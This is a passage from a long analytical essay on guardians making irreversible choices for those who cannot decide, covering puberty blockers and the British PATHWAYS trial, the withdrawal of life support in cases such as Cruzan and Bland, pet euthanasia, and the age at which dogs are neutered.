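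The effects of puberty suppression on the brain are the least understood. The protocol calls the concern about thinking and memory "entirely theoretical" and states that there are no scientific reports of harm in these patients. But it later cites a report of changed IQ in gender dysphoria and a study in which longer treatment was associated with worse parent-rated planning and self-control. Jorgensen and colleagues describe one twelve-year-old whose IQ fell by ten points over 28 months, and sheep whose spatial memory stayed impaired after the drug was stopped. This evidence does not prove that the treatment harms children, but it justifies studying the question.

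### From blockers to hormones

According to King's College London, between 92 and 100 per cent of patients who start blockers go on with medical transition. The usual next step is oestrogen or testosterone, which causes permanent changes, such as the deeper voice that testosterone produces. A child who goes straight from early blockers to these hormones may also never produce mature sperm or eggs. Jorgensen and colleagues treat it as certain that such patients will be unable to have biological children, whereas the protocol describes fertility in birth-registered females after suppression as robust. Doctors can offer to freeze eggs or sperm first, but fewer than 5 per cent of American adolescents on blockers or hormones had tried it, although about half or more of those surveyed expected to want children.

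One explanation for the high figure is that blockers cause gender dysphoria to persist when it would otherwise have passed. In older studies, most children with gender dysphoria lost it during puberty or before, including 67 per cent of those who met the full criteria for a diagnosis. If puberty itself helps resolve the dysphoria in some children, blockers would prevent that. But those studies began with younger children, many of whom would never have asked for blockers, so they are only loosely comparable to the children who take them.

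*Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, an article by R. Lee, offers the opposite explanation. Clinics give blockers to young people who are already firmly transgender, and these same people later want hormones, so the drug need not have caused them to continue. Dutch interviews support this up to a point. Every patient who continued to further treatment said that they had been certain from the start and had not used the blockers as time to think. If so, the drug did not serve the purpose that justified calling it a pause. Lee shows that the figure doesn't prove locking-in, but it doesn't disprove it either, since a patient who was certain at twelve might still have changed her mind by fifteen if puberty had gone on.

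### What an ordinary puberty makes permanent

Refusing blockers also has lasting effects. Puberty begins at around ten or eleven, so a rule that makes everyone wait until eighteen lets nearly all of it happen. Lee lists breasts, wider hips, a changed jaw and a deeper voice, and notes that adults later pay for risky operations to reverse these changes and that surgery can't reverse some of them.

Waiting closes off more options for adolescents registered male at birth than for those registered female. Oestrogen taken in adulthood will not raise a voice that has already deepened or shrink a jaw. After a female puberty, testosterone can still lower the voice, and a surgeon can remove breasts. However, most of the adolescents who now attend the clinics were registered female.

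| | What acting early may make permanent | What waiting until eighteen makes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant for a profoundly deaf baby | Loss of any natural hearing left in that ear | Loss of most of the chance of fluent speech |
| Blockers, registered male | Weaker bones, and infertility if oestrogen follows directly | Deep voice, male face and frame, greater height |
| Blockers, registered female | Weaker bones, and possibly infertility if testosterone follows directly | Wider hips, and breasts that only surgery can remove |

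The evidence of benefit is also much stronger for implants. Researchers agree that hearing early helps a child learn to speak. For blockers, a review commissioned by the National Health Service (NHS) in England found little change in dysphoria, mental health or quality of life during treatment. A British study found no significant improvement after one, two or three years. Another study found less anxiety and depression within months, but it mixed patients on blockers with patients on hormones. Lee cites research linking refusal to worse mental health and more suicidal behaviour. Those studies are observational, and clinics may be more willing to treat adolescents who are already more stable, which could explain some of the link. King's College London says there is no basis for the claim that suicides rose after Britain restricted the drugs.

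However, a patient who stays the same on puberty suppression has still benefited if she would otherwise have got worse as her body changed. Studies without a comparison group can't detect this benefit.

### Two uses of the open future

Both sides appeal to Feinberg's open-future principle. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that delaying medical transition until adulthood fits that principle best, because delay preserves fertility, sexual function and bone health until the patient is an adult and can decide. Lee concludes that refusing blockers closes more options, because the adult can never have the body that an unwanted puberty ruled out.

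Counting closed options won't settle whether to intervene or wait. Each side gives most weight to the options it thinks a person will care about, and Feinberg's right to an open future, as Millum objected, doesn't rank them. A guardian has to consider this particular child's interests and probable future, including how likely she is to want children or to go on wanting a different body, and how badly she would miss either one.

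Lee also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the open future. Patients usually ask for puberty suppression, whereas babies don't ask for genital surgery or an implant. Lee argues that an adolescent who is competent to decide already holds the adult right, so nobody needs to keep it in trust for her, and that a less mature adolescent's wishes are still the best guide to what she will want as an adult. Jorgensen and colleagues answer that teenagers reason well but give too much weight to the near future. In interviews, adolescents said that uncertainty about long-term harm would not stop them from taking blockers. A Dutch clinician who had to judge whether patients could appreciate such consequences thought "most 11 year-olds aren't quite able to do that yet".

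The child's request should count for a lot. It shows what she suffers now, which she knows better than anyone else, and it rules out the worst kind of case, in which adults alter a child's body to suit themselves. It is weaker evidence of what she will want at thirty, especially on matters such as parenthood that an eleven-year-old has hardly begun to think about.

### The law and the British trial

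Many governments have become more cautious. Finland, Sweden and Denmark have restricted blockers while still allowing some use. In the United States, more than twenty states prohibit the treatment for minors, and the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in June 2025. By the start of 2025, the NHS had stopped prescribing blockers to under-18s for gender incongruence, and since then the United Kingdom has banned their supply for that purpose without an NHS prescription. Beaney (2026), in *High Court gives go-ahead for UK puberty blocker trial to continue*, quotes the government's medicines commission, which found "currently an unacceptable safety risk" in prescribing them. But the commission found no safety data that would rule out prescribing by properly trained and resourced clinicians, which suggests it was as worried about the circumstances of prescribing as about the drug.

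The British restriction exempts approved clinical trials, and King's College London has designed one that would randomly assign 226 young people under sixteen to start puberty blockers immediately or after a year. Participants must want the drug, have had gender incongruence for at least two years, and have a parent's consent. After one year, researchers could compare treated with untreated patients, and after two years, they could compare patients treated for two years with those treated for one. They would measure quality of life, mood, gender identity, bones and cognition, and scan some participants' brains.

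Regulators approved the PATHWAYS trial in November 2025, the government paused it in February 2026 after the medicines regulator (MHRA) raised concerns, and regulators approved a revised version in June, according to the Health Research Authority's *An update on the PATHWAYS TRIAL* (2026). The MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial* adds that the regulator took independent advice on the new safeguards. These include minimum ages of 11 for those registered female and 12 for those registered male. The MHRA's chief scientific officer had proposed a minimum age of 14 before posts on his social media account led him to withdraw from the case.

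In March 2026 the NHS also paused new prescriptions of oestrogen and testosterone for under-18s with gender incongruence. This created a practical problem for the idea of blockers as a "pause", because participants might have no hormone treatment to move on to before they turned 18. The regulator assumed that many participants wanted blockers so that they could transition later without the physical changes of an unwanted puberty, and it feared that an eleven-year-old might have to stay on them for seven years. The ethics committee held that the trial did not aim to facilitate transition. King's could not promise a later hormone trial, though officials said that the NHS policy would not prevent one.

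In *Bayswater Support Group v Health Research Authority*, campaigners asked the High Court to stop the trial. Chamberlain (2026) refused in July. He found none of their grounds arguable, but he also considered the effects of a temporary halt, which would have lasted at least five months. Some participants would have turned sixteen and lost their place, and others might have bought hormones online and taken them unsupervised. Without a halt, he expected no one to receive a dose before November 2026, and fewer than twenty children could have received the drug by the end of December, under close monitoring. He therefore weighed delay as a harm like any other.

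If many patients in the trial's delayed group no longer want blockers after a year of puberty, that would suggest that waiting lets some of them settle. But the delayed group starts treatment after that year, so the trial can't show what going through all of puberty would have done. The 300 untreated young people whom researchers will also follow can't show this either, because the protocol excludes from that group anyone who is eligible for blockers and wants them. Everyone will also know who is getting the drug, because the changes of puberty are visible. A child who gets a drug she has wanted for years may report feeling better for that reason alone, and one told to wait may report feeling worse. King's replies that knowing one's puberty has stopped is part of the treatment, which is fair, but this kind of relief may not last.

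### The problem of later approval

Asking adults whether they are glad they had implants or blockers as children may not settle whether their guardians chose well, because an intervention can shape the preferences by which its recipient later judges it. A woman who has heard since infancy has hearing friends, a job that depends on speech and a taste for music, and she will be glad that her parents chose the implant. If they had refused it, she might have married a Deaf man, come to love signed poetry and been glad of their decision.

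The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of reasoning in 2009, with deafness among her examples. Parents who decline to treat a deaf baby may correctly predict that he will grow up thankful. Harman argues that his gratitude doesn't show they chose the better life for him, because a person can reasonably be attached to the life he has, and to the people in it, even if another life would have been better.

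The research on transition shows the same pattern. Studies often find that only 1 or 2 per cent of patients regret it, though most of those patients transitioned as adults, and many dropped out of contact. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite a study of 15 adults whom doctors had refused treatment as adolescents. Eleven had found other ways to cope and had no regrets. The sample is very small, and the clinic presumably turned away those it thought least suited to treatment. But if most people approve of whatever happened to them, a guardian can't use their approval to decide which course to take.

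A ward's later approval can be weak evidence that an intervention was good for her. Suppose that a guardian thinks an intervention equally likely to be good or bad for a ward, and that 90 per cent of people would later approve if it was good for them and 80 per cent would if it was bad. If the ward approves, the probability that it was good rises from 50 to only about 53 per cent, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) is 0.53. If she disapproves, the probability falls to 33 per cent, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) is 0.33. Regret is stronger evidence because it occurs despite people's general tendency to make peace with their lives.

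But regret is hard to count. In one survey, only 24 per cent of people who had stopped or reversed their transition had told their clinic, and among those who transitioned as adults, regret often took eight to ten years to appear. Other people's hostility can also make someone regret a treatment that was good in itself.

Better evidence would come from asking the same questions of people the intervention changed and similar people it did not. It would include facts that don't depend on anyone's outlook, such as fractures, whether those who try to have a child succeed, or whether a deaf child can follow a conversation at dinner. It would also record what the ward cared about beforehand, so that researchers could judge the result by her earlier aims as well as her later ones. The British trial will ask participants for their personal priorities, and its funder has agreed to pay for a study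 that follows them into adulthood, if regulators approve it. The medicines regulator has advised that the follow-up might need to last twenty years.

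## Withdrawing life support and euthanising sick animals

When a patient dies because her family agreed to stop treatment, the decision can't be reversed. Her death also removes most of the evidence about whether it was a mistake, since nobody can ask her. Guardians still often have to make this decision, because ventilators and feeding tubes can keep people alive long after an injury has left them unable to choose. Owners and vets make a similar decision for most pet dogs.

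### Cruzan, Bland and James

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when her car overturned in Missouri in January 1983. Paramedics restarted her heart, but her brain had gone without oxygen for 12 to 14 minutes. Surgeons put a feeding tube into her stomach to help her recover, but she never did. She remained in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient breathes, wakes and sleeps but shows no sign of awareness. Experts thought she could live like that for another thirty years.

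Cruzan's parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding. A former housemate testified that Cruzan had said she would not want to live unless she could be at least "half way" normal. Missouri's highest court found this testimony unreliable and refused the request. It required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not".

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of an incompetent patient's wishes before life support was withdrawn. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of error. If a judge wrongly keeps a patient alive, the mistake can still be corrected or softened, because new evidence of her wishes may emerge or medicine may advance, but wrongly letting her die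 can't be undone.

A little algebra shows what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose that wrongly ending a life is *k* times as bad as wrongly prolonging one, and that *p* is the probability that the patient would have wanted life support stopped. Stopping it does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). The judge therefore has to be more than 50 per cent sure if the two errors are equally bad, and more than 80 per cent sure if wrongly ending a life is four times as bad.

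Justice William Brennan, dissenting, saw much less difference between the two errors. For the patient, he wrote, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable", because nobody can undo years of treatment she would have refused. He also disputed Rehnquist's description of continued feeding as the status quo, since the feeding continued only because the state had overruled her family. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, noted that few people leave formal instructions, citing a survey in which 56 per cent had told relatives their wishes about life support but only 15 per cent had filled in a living will.

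Brennan thought it unlikely that new evidence would appear. Within months, former colleagues who remembered other conversations with Cruzan came forward, and a Missouri judge let her parents stop the feeding. She died in December 1990. So Rehnquist was right that a living patient can benefit from late evidence, but by then Cruzan had spent almost eight years in a condition she had probably not wanted.

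Tony Bland was 17 when the crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 starved his brain of oxygen. He had never said what he would want. English law does not use substituted judgment, so in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993) the House of Lords had to decide what was good for someone who felt nothing. Lord Goff thought the right question was whether continuing treatment was in Bland's best interests, not whether dying was, because doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent only if the treatment serves his interests. Feeding could no longer do Bland any good, so his doctors had no duty to continue it. Lord Mustill agreed with the result but said that Bland had "no best interests of any kind".

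Cruzan and Bland were in much the same condition, but Cruzan's parents had to prove in Missouri that she would have wanted to stop treatment, while Bland's doctors in England needed a reason to continue it. Lord Goff's approach is safe only if the diagnosis is right, since treatment is futile only when the patient can't recover. To guard against misdiagnosis, the British Medical Association had advised doctors to attempt rehabilitation for at least six months, to wait a year before confirming the diagnosis, and to get two independent doctors to agree. Bland had been unaware for more than three years, well beyond the one-year wait.

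David James had been in intensive care for months, with a stroke and repeated infections, but he seemed to recognise his family and enjoy their visits. His hospital wanted permission to withhold painful treatments, such as restarting his heart, if he got worse. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court started from a strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's best interests. It held that treatment is worthwhile if it returns the patient to a life that he himself would value, even if it doesn't cure him. The first judge had therefore been right to refuse permission. The Court of Appeal was also right to grant it later, because by then James had become much worse. The first refusal did little harm because the hospital could come back with new facts, as it later did.

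The same court has since ruled that *Bland* did not require doctors to seek a judge's approval every time, as Scottish Legal News reports in *Supreme Court*. If relatives and doctors agree and follow the guidance, they can stop feeding a patient without a court hearing.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Cruzan and Bland had been unaware for years before a judge considered their cases, but in intensive care, families often decide within days of the injury whether to continue life support. *Burying our mistakes*, a 2020 paper on the ethics of these decisions, notes that as many as 70 per cent of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment.

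This makes it hard to find out whether the forecasts are accurate. When a doctor expects a patient to die and advises the family to stop treatment, the patient dies and the forecast is recorded as correct. Suppose 100 patients have the same alarming scan. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80, who all die, and continue treating the other 20, of whom 6 recover. The hospital's records show that 94 of the 100 patients did badly, which persuades the next family to stop treatment. But if the two groups were alike, 24 of the 80 would have recovered with continued treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) warns that software trained on such records could make the problem worse.

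The 80 probably were not like the 20, since doctors go on treating the patients they have most hope for. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tried to allow for this. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024), they used data on 1,392 people with traumatic brain injuries in intensive care at 18 American trauma centres. They calculated how likely doctors were to withdraw life support from each patient, based on the patient's injuries and circumstances. They then matched patients who had died after withdrawal with others who had been about as likely to have it withdrawn but stayed on treatment.

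Ninety patients had died after withdrawal, typically on the fifth or sixth day, and the researchers found matches for 80 of them. Of the 56 matched patients they could follow for six months, 31 died anyway. More than 30 per cent of the survivors, or about 8 of the 56, became at least partly independent, which can mean only managing alone at home for eight hours a day. In the group most likely to have treatment withdrawn, nobody had reached that level of independence at six months, but some had at twelve.

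One in seven is much lower than 30 per cent, though few families would call it hopeless. It may also be too high, because the researchers could match patients only on what the records contained, and doctors at the bedside may have seen signs that a patient was worse off than the records showed. The records also didn't show which patients had told their families that they would refuse a life of dependence. For those patients, withdrawal may have been right whatever the odds.

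More recent work suggests that recovery also takes longer than doctors used to think. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by two years. These patients had already survived three months, so the figure does not give the odds for someone on the third day. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, says that people who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury. This study and the Boston one drew patients from the same registry, so they are not fully independent. UCSF's *Long-Term Prognosis for Some Patients With Severe Brain Injury Better Than Expected* describes an earlier study of 484 people with moderate to severe injuries. Within a year, a quarter of those who had been in a vegetative state knew who they were,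 where they were and the date.

Professional guidance has moved slightly towards waiting. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying the decision for at least 72 hours. It also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors had delayed withdrawal to arrange organ donation. A 72-hour wait prevents the hastiest decisions, but if Eagle is right, it is too short for many head injuries. The 2026 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* found no reliable predictor of a poor outcome in patients with prolonged seizures. The best evidence on the accuracy of forecasts would come from patients whose treatment is not withdrawn, because their outcomes can show that a forecast was wrong. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication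 after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied such a group at several hospitals.

### Awareness that a bedside examination misses

Lord Goff's reasoning depended on Bland being completely unaware. Bland's scans supported this, because they showed more fluid than brain. Most patients' scans are less clear, and a bedside examination can miss someone who understands but can't move.

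In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) asked patients at six centres to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. They recorded the patients' brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 showed a response in their brain activity.

Among patients whom examiners had judged to be in a coma or a vegetative state, the proportion works out at about one in five. People often quote the result as one in four "vegetative" patients, and *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on suffering in these patients, gives that as the upper figure. But about half of the 60 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The proportion also varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, and most of the patients had already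 survived for months, so nobody should apply it to a patient in the first week.

A negative result is little evidence that a patient is unconscious. Bodien and colleagues gave the same tests to 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and only 38 per cent of them passed. A family can still take a positive result as strong evidence that the patient is conscious.

Finding that a patient is aware does not settle whether to continue life support. An aware patient can enjoy her daughter's voice, but she can also be in pain or frightened, and unable to tell anyone. Her guardians have to weigh her life as the court weighed James's. They also have one more reason to wait, because she may become able to communicate. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that one such patient had answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and walking around his home for the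 other.

### Treatment for a trial period

Doctors can use a time-limited trial to wait for better evidence. They agree with the family to give a treatment for a fixed period, such as two weeks on a ventilator, and decide beforehand which signs would count as improvement and what they will do if none appear. In 2021 Dong Chang and colleagues reported on three public hospitals in Los Angeles that had trained doctors to do this with very ill patients. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, while the death rate stayed at about 58 per cent. This suggests that trials need not prolong treatment, but few of these patients had the kind of injury in which waiting two weeks can change the prognosis.

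A trial of a treatment works only if doctors are allowed to stop it. Cruzan's feeding tube was in effect a failed trial, because surgeons put it in to help her recover and then nobody could lawfully take it out. Under such a rule, families who fear that outcome have a reason to refuse the tube, and some patients who would have recovered will die. Lord Goff treated stopping a treatment as no different from never starting it. This lets doctors try a treatment without committing the patient to it for life, though many people find it hard to accept that the two are equivalent.

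Stopping later can also be harder on everyone. In the first days, a patient may need a ventilator and will die soon after doctors remove it. A few weeks later, he may breathe unaided, and then doctors can let him die only by withholding food and water or by leaving an infection untreated. The sociologists Jenny and Celia Kitzinger interviewed families who felt they had missed a "window of opportunity" in this way. Waiting can therefore remove an option, as it does for a deaf baby, and the patient may live for decades in a state he would have refused.

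How often this happens is uncertain. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a Dutch study of head injuries, found that only ten patients remained unresponsive during follow-up. There would probably have been more if doctors had not withdrawn treatment from 123 others. Survival with a severe disability is much more common.

It is also hard to know which states a person would refuse. Lord Mustill imagined a rational patient trapped in an unresponsive body, and said he could understand a doctor who thought a quick, painless lethal injection was the only possible decision, though it would be unlawful. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but can move little except their eyes. Of the 65 who rated their happiness, 47 said they were happy. Many of those invited did not reply, and the unhappiest may have been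 among them. Still, healthy people seem to be poor judges of how such a life feels. A guardian should probably give less weight to an old remark that such a life would be miserable than to a settled conviction, such as a religious belief or a lifelong horror of depending on others.

### Putting an animal down

Vets routinely give animals lethal injections, which Lord Goff said no doctor may give a patient. They inject an overdose of a barbiturate, and the animal loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes. In England, an owner who leaves a dying dog in pain may commit the offence of causing unnecessary suffering, but the offence does not cover humane killing, even of a healthy dog. In 2021, Camilla Pegram and colleagues examined almost 30,000 deaths of British dogs and found that about nine in ten were by euthanasia.

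Forecasts about animals are therefore self-fulfilling even more often than forecasts about people. If a textbook gives dogs with a certain tumour three months to live, that figure partly reflects how long their owners waited before having them put down. Money also affects the decision. Manuel Boller and colleagues (2020) studied dogs with a twisted stomach, which kills quickly but can usually be corrected by surgery. Owners had 37 per cent of the uninsured dogs put down before surgery, compared with 10 per cent of the insured ones. Differences in health are unlikely to explain that gap, so many of the uninsured dogs probably died because of the cost of treatment. A family without savings may have no alternative, but they should not say they did it in the dog's best interests.

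Many owners use a scale that the American vet Alice Villalobos published in 2004. They give the animal up to ten points each for freedom from pain, appetite, hydration, cleanliness, happiness, mobility, and having more good days than bad. A total above 35 suggests that its quality of life is still acceptable. The scale is useful because it makes owners consider problems they might rather ignore. But the cut-off comes from clinical judgment, and adding up the points can hide what matters most, since a dog that scores zero for freedom from pain and six on everything else still gets 36.

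Researchers build scales more slowly. They collect the words owners use about sick and healthy animals, turn them into questions, and drop the questions that owners misread or that add nothing. Then they check whether the scores separate sick animals from healthy ones, stay stable while the animal's condition is stable, and improve when treatment works. Jacqueline Reid and colleagues developed a 46-question form for dogs this way in 2013, and its scores distinguished sick dogs from healthy ones. Zoe Belshaw and colleagues reviewed the scales for dogs in 2015 and found that few had been through all of these checks.

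Even a well-tested scale depends on the judgment of whoever fills it in. In 2012 Michael Conzemius and Richard Evans studied 58 lame dogs that were getting a placebo in a drug trial. About four times in ten, the owners reported an improvement that a force-measuring plate did not confirm, and the vets did no better. A scale can show that a dog is worse than it was last month, but testing the scale cannot establish the score at which the dog would be better off dead.

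The dog can't tell anyone what it wants either, but a vet can find out a good deal about what an animal wants now, such as whether it will get up for food, whether it seeks company, and whether it moves more freely after a painkiller. These wants don't amount to a wish to live or to die, which would need some idea of a future. A cat that struggles on the table is afraid of being held. A cat that has stopped eating may only be nauseous, and has not "given up", as owners sometimes put it. A few days of anti-sickness medicine would show whether nausea is the cause, which is in effect a time-limited trial.

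### Whether a painless death harms an animal

Many animal welfare scientists hold that how an animal dies affects its welfare but that death itself does not, because a dead animal feels nothing. On this view, killing a healthy dog painlessly doesn't reduce its welfare, though it may be wrong for some other reason.

The vet James Yeates argued against this in "Death Is a Welfare Issue" (2010). Welfare includes good experiences, not only the absence of bad ones, and death prevents all the good experiences an animal would have had. Anyone who says that euthanasia is good for a suffering dog is already comparing death with the life ahead of it, since the dog will not be around to enjoy the relief. If death can be better than that life, it can also be worse. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen (2018) traced the opposing view to measuring welfare at one moment, when a guardian ought to compare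 the whole lives that the animal might lead. If only one moment counted, a painless lethal injection would always be better than a painful treatment, and a vet could not justify setting a puppy's broken leg.

Some philosophers reply that an animal can't lose a future it has no interest in. Ruth Cigman argued in 1981 that death is a misfortune only for someone with desires that give her a reason to go on living, such as wanting to see her children grow up. Dogs presumably have no such desires, but neither do newborn babies, and hardly anyone thinks that a baby loses nothing by dying. Jeff McMahan holds that an animal does lose its future, but that the loss counts for less because so little memory or intention connects the dog today with the dog three years from now.

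Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who worked with vets, concluded from the same limits that owners should be slow to make their animals suffer for a longer life. He doubted that animals can weigh present suffering against future life. A woman having chemotherapy can tell herself that the sickness will pass and that she is enduring it to live longer, but a dog just feels sick. This is a good reason to refuse a harsh treatment that would give an old dog two more months, but a poor reason to refuse a week of pain that would give a young one ten more years, even if McMahan is right and those years count for only half.

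Vets often tell owners that a week too early is better than a day too late. This is probably true for an old dog with bone cancer, because the extra week would not be a good one and the last day could be agony. Rehnquist's argument for keeping the patient alive is weak when she has only days left and will spend them in pain. But the saying is bad advice for a three-year-old dog with an uncertain diagnosis. If that dog is put down too early, it may lose ten years of life, and neither the owner nor the vet will learn that it would have recovered.

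## Neutering pets and trimming hens' beaks

Most animals that people permanently alter are healthy and live with the result for years. American vets remove the testicles or ovaries of most pet dogs, often in their first year, and American hatcheries routinely shorten the beaks of laying hens. These animals can't tell us whether they are better off, but researchers have several ways to find out how they fare.

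### How researchers judge an animal's welfare

Animal welfare scientists usually start with health, because disease, injury and early death are easy to count and nearly always bad for the animal. But a sow in a stall too narrow to turn round in may have no wound or infection and still be miserable. Researchers also watch for behaviour such as limping, hiding or pacing, and check whether an animal can do what its species is strongly inclined to do. Behaviour can be hard to interpret, since a quiet hen may be content, ill or frightened.

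Preference tests let the animal choose. In the 1960s a British government committee advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages and favoured a heavier mesh. When Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire. A choice doesn't show how much an animal wants something, so other researchers test how hard it will work to get it. In 2003 Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby found that hens about to lay worked at least as hard to reach a nest as they did to reach food after four hours without any. Animals can also want what is bad for them. Dogs, for example, will eat chocolate, which is poisonous to them.

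Feelings are the hardest thing to measure, because researchers can only infer them. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered chickens two feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most, which is hard to explain unless lameness hurts. Emma Harding and colleagues (2004) taught rats that one tone meant food and another meant an unpleasant noise. When the researchers played tones in between, rats from unpredictable housing were slower to respond as if food were coming, which resembles pessimism in people.

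Preference tests work much better for surroundings than for surgery, because a hen can walk on two floors and pick one, but a dog can't compare life with and without testicles. Castration also removes much of the desire to mate, so a castrated dog may have lost something even if he isn't frustrated. A ward's later approval of a cochlear implant is weak evidence for much the same reason. The evidence on neutering therefore comes mostly from health records.

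### Who benefits from neutering

Spaying can benefit a female dog a good deal. It removes her ovaries and often her womb, and it prevents pyometra, a womb infection that can kill her. In 2001, Agneta Egenvall and colleagues estimated from Swedish insurance records that nearly a quarter of unspayed bitches get pyometra by the age of ten. Vets have also long recommended early spaying to prevent mammary tumours, but the evidence is weaker than they used to think. Guirguis and Beggs (2025), in *Systematic Review*, examined thirteen papers on the subject, and six found no protection. A male dog usually gains less from castration. It prevents testicular tumours and an enlarged prostate, but drugs usually control the prostate trouble well.

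Owners also benefit from neutering. They have no puppies to place, and a castrated male may roam, mount and mark less. Some of this also helps the pet, since an owner who can't stand the smell of a tomcat's urine may give him away. As with Ashley's parents, one can ask whether something else, such as a fence or better training, could give the owner the same relief.

Shelters neuter animals mainly to prevent unwanted litters, because many shelters kill animals that nobody adopts. Preventing litters does not benefit the neutered animal, and it is odd to say that it benefits kittens who never exist. It more clearly benefits cats already in the shelter, who have fewer kittens to compete with for homes. The size of this benefit is uncertain. The World Small Animal Veterinary Association (WSAVA, 2024), in its guidelines on controlling reproduction, finds it unclear whether cheap neutering programmes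 reduce the number of animals entering shelters.

Judges now refuse to authorise sterilising a woman for society's benefit, but most people accept that reasoning for a cat. One defence is that a cat presumably doesn't plan to have kittens. Another is that preventing her from mating without neutering her may take more from her than the operation does. An owner can walk a dog on a lead, but a female cat that goes outdoors will find a mate, so she would have to stay indoors for life. WSAVA recommends neutering female cats before puberty, either surgically or with drugs, and states that ordinary-sized cats can have the surgery at three or four months without harm to their health, lifespan or behaviour. Neutered cats do become more prone to obesity and diabetes, which owners can partly prevent with less food and more exercise. *Should we recommend spaying cats for mammary tumour prevention* describes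 a Swiss registry of 41,045 cats in which spayed females had 38 per cent lower odds of mammary tumours but higher odds of lymphoma and two other cancers.

### Golden Retrievers and Chihuahuas

The best age to neuter a dog seems to depend on its breed. *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020) used records from the veterinary hospital at the University of California, Davis, which covered fifteen years for most breeds. It compared neutered dogs with intact ones of the same breed and sex for three joint disorders (malformed hips, malformed elbows and a torn knee ligament) and four cancers. The table gives the results for 1,247 Golden Retrievers.

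| Golden Retrievers | Joint disorder, males | Joint disorder, females | Cancer, males | Cancer, females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 5% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| Neutered before 6 months | 25% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| Neutered at 6–11 months | 11% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

Among 1,037 Chihuahuas, by contrast, joint disorders were rare and fewer than 5 per cent of the dogs had any of the cancers, with no evident increase after neutering at any age.

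Removing a puppy's testicles or ovaries keeps its growth plates open longer, so its bones keep growing. This may explain the effect on joints, because the extra growth may leave them badly aligned. Ashley's doctors did the opposite when they gave her oestrogen to close her growth plates early. Poor alignment probably matters more in a heavy dog, but weight can't be the whole explanation, because Great Danes showed no increase in joint problems.

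*Assisting decision-making on age of neutering for German Short/Wirehaired Pointer, Mastiff, Newfoundland* (Hart, Thigpen and colleagues, 2024) added five large breeds to guidelines on neutering age, bringing the total to 40. Of the female pointers neutered before six months, 38 per cent had a joint disorder, compared with 2 per cent of intact females. The updated guidelines advise owners to leave female Golden Retrievers intact.

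Hospital records can mislead, however. Owners who neuter a puppy early may also be quicker to have a limp X-rayed, so their dogs would be diagnosed more often even if they had no more disease. *Gonadectomy and Its Association with Orthopedic and Neoplastic Disorders*, a Belgian study, notes that some of its apparently healthy dogs may have been diagnosed at another practice.

Another problem is that the spayed females had more time to fall ill. Across the 35 breeds, the Davis hospital last saw them at an average age of 5.7 years, compared with 4.7 for intact females. Hart and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and also looked separately at dogs the hospital had seen at eight or older. Among these, 18 per cent of early-neutered male Golden Retrievers had a joint disorder, compared with 3 per cent of intact males, though the groups were too small for a proper test.

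Short follow-up can also hide the benefits of spaying. Only 4 per cent of the intact female Golden Retrievers had a record of pyometra, far below Egenvall's estimate of nearly a quarter by age ten. Most of the dogs probably dropped out of the records before the age when the infection becomes common. Bad hips tend to show up earlier, so a study like this will record a larger share of spaying's harms than of its benefits.

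Some of the differences will also be due to chance. With 35 breeds, two sexes, four neutering ages and two groups of diseases, there are 560 possible comparisons, and about 28 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold even if neutering had no effect. Hart and colleagues reduced this number by first testing for any difference between the groups, but some of their weaker findings are probably still due to chance. In small groups, a few cases can also produce an alarming percentage. Cancer affected 40 per cent of the female Collies neutered before six months, but the study had only 37 spayed Collies of all neutering ages, and two sick dogs out of five would give the same figure.

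Researchers can get more from records by writing down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then selecting and weighting the records to imitate it. *Later-age neutering causes lower risk of early‐onset urinary incontinence than early neutering* did this with British data. The method avoids some common mistakes, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences between owners.

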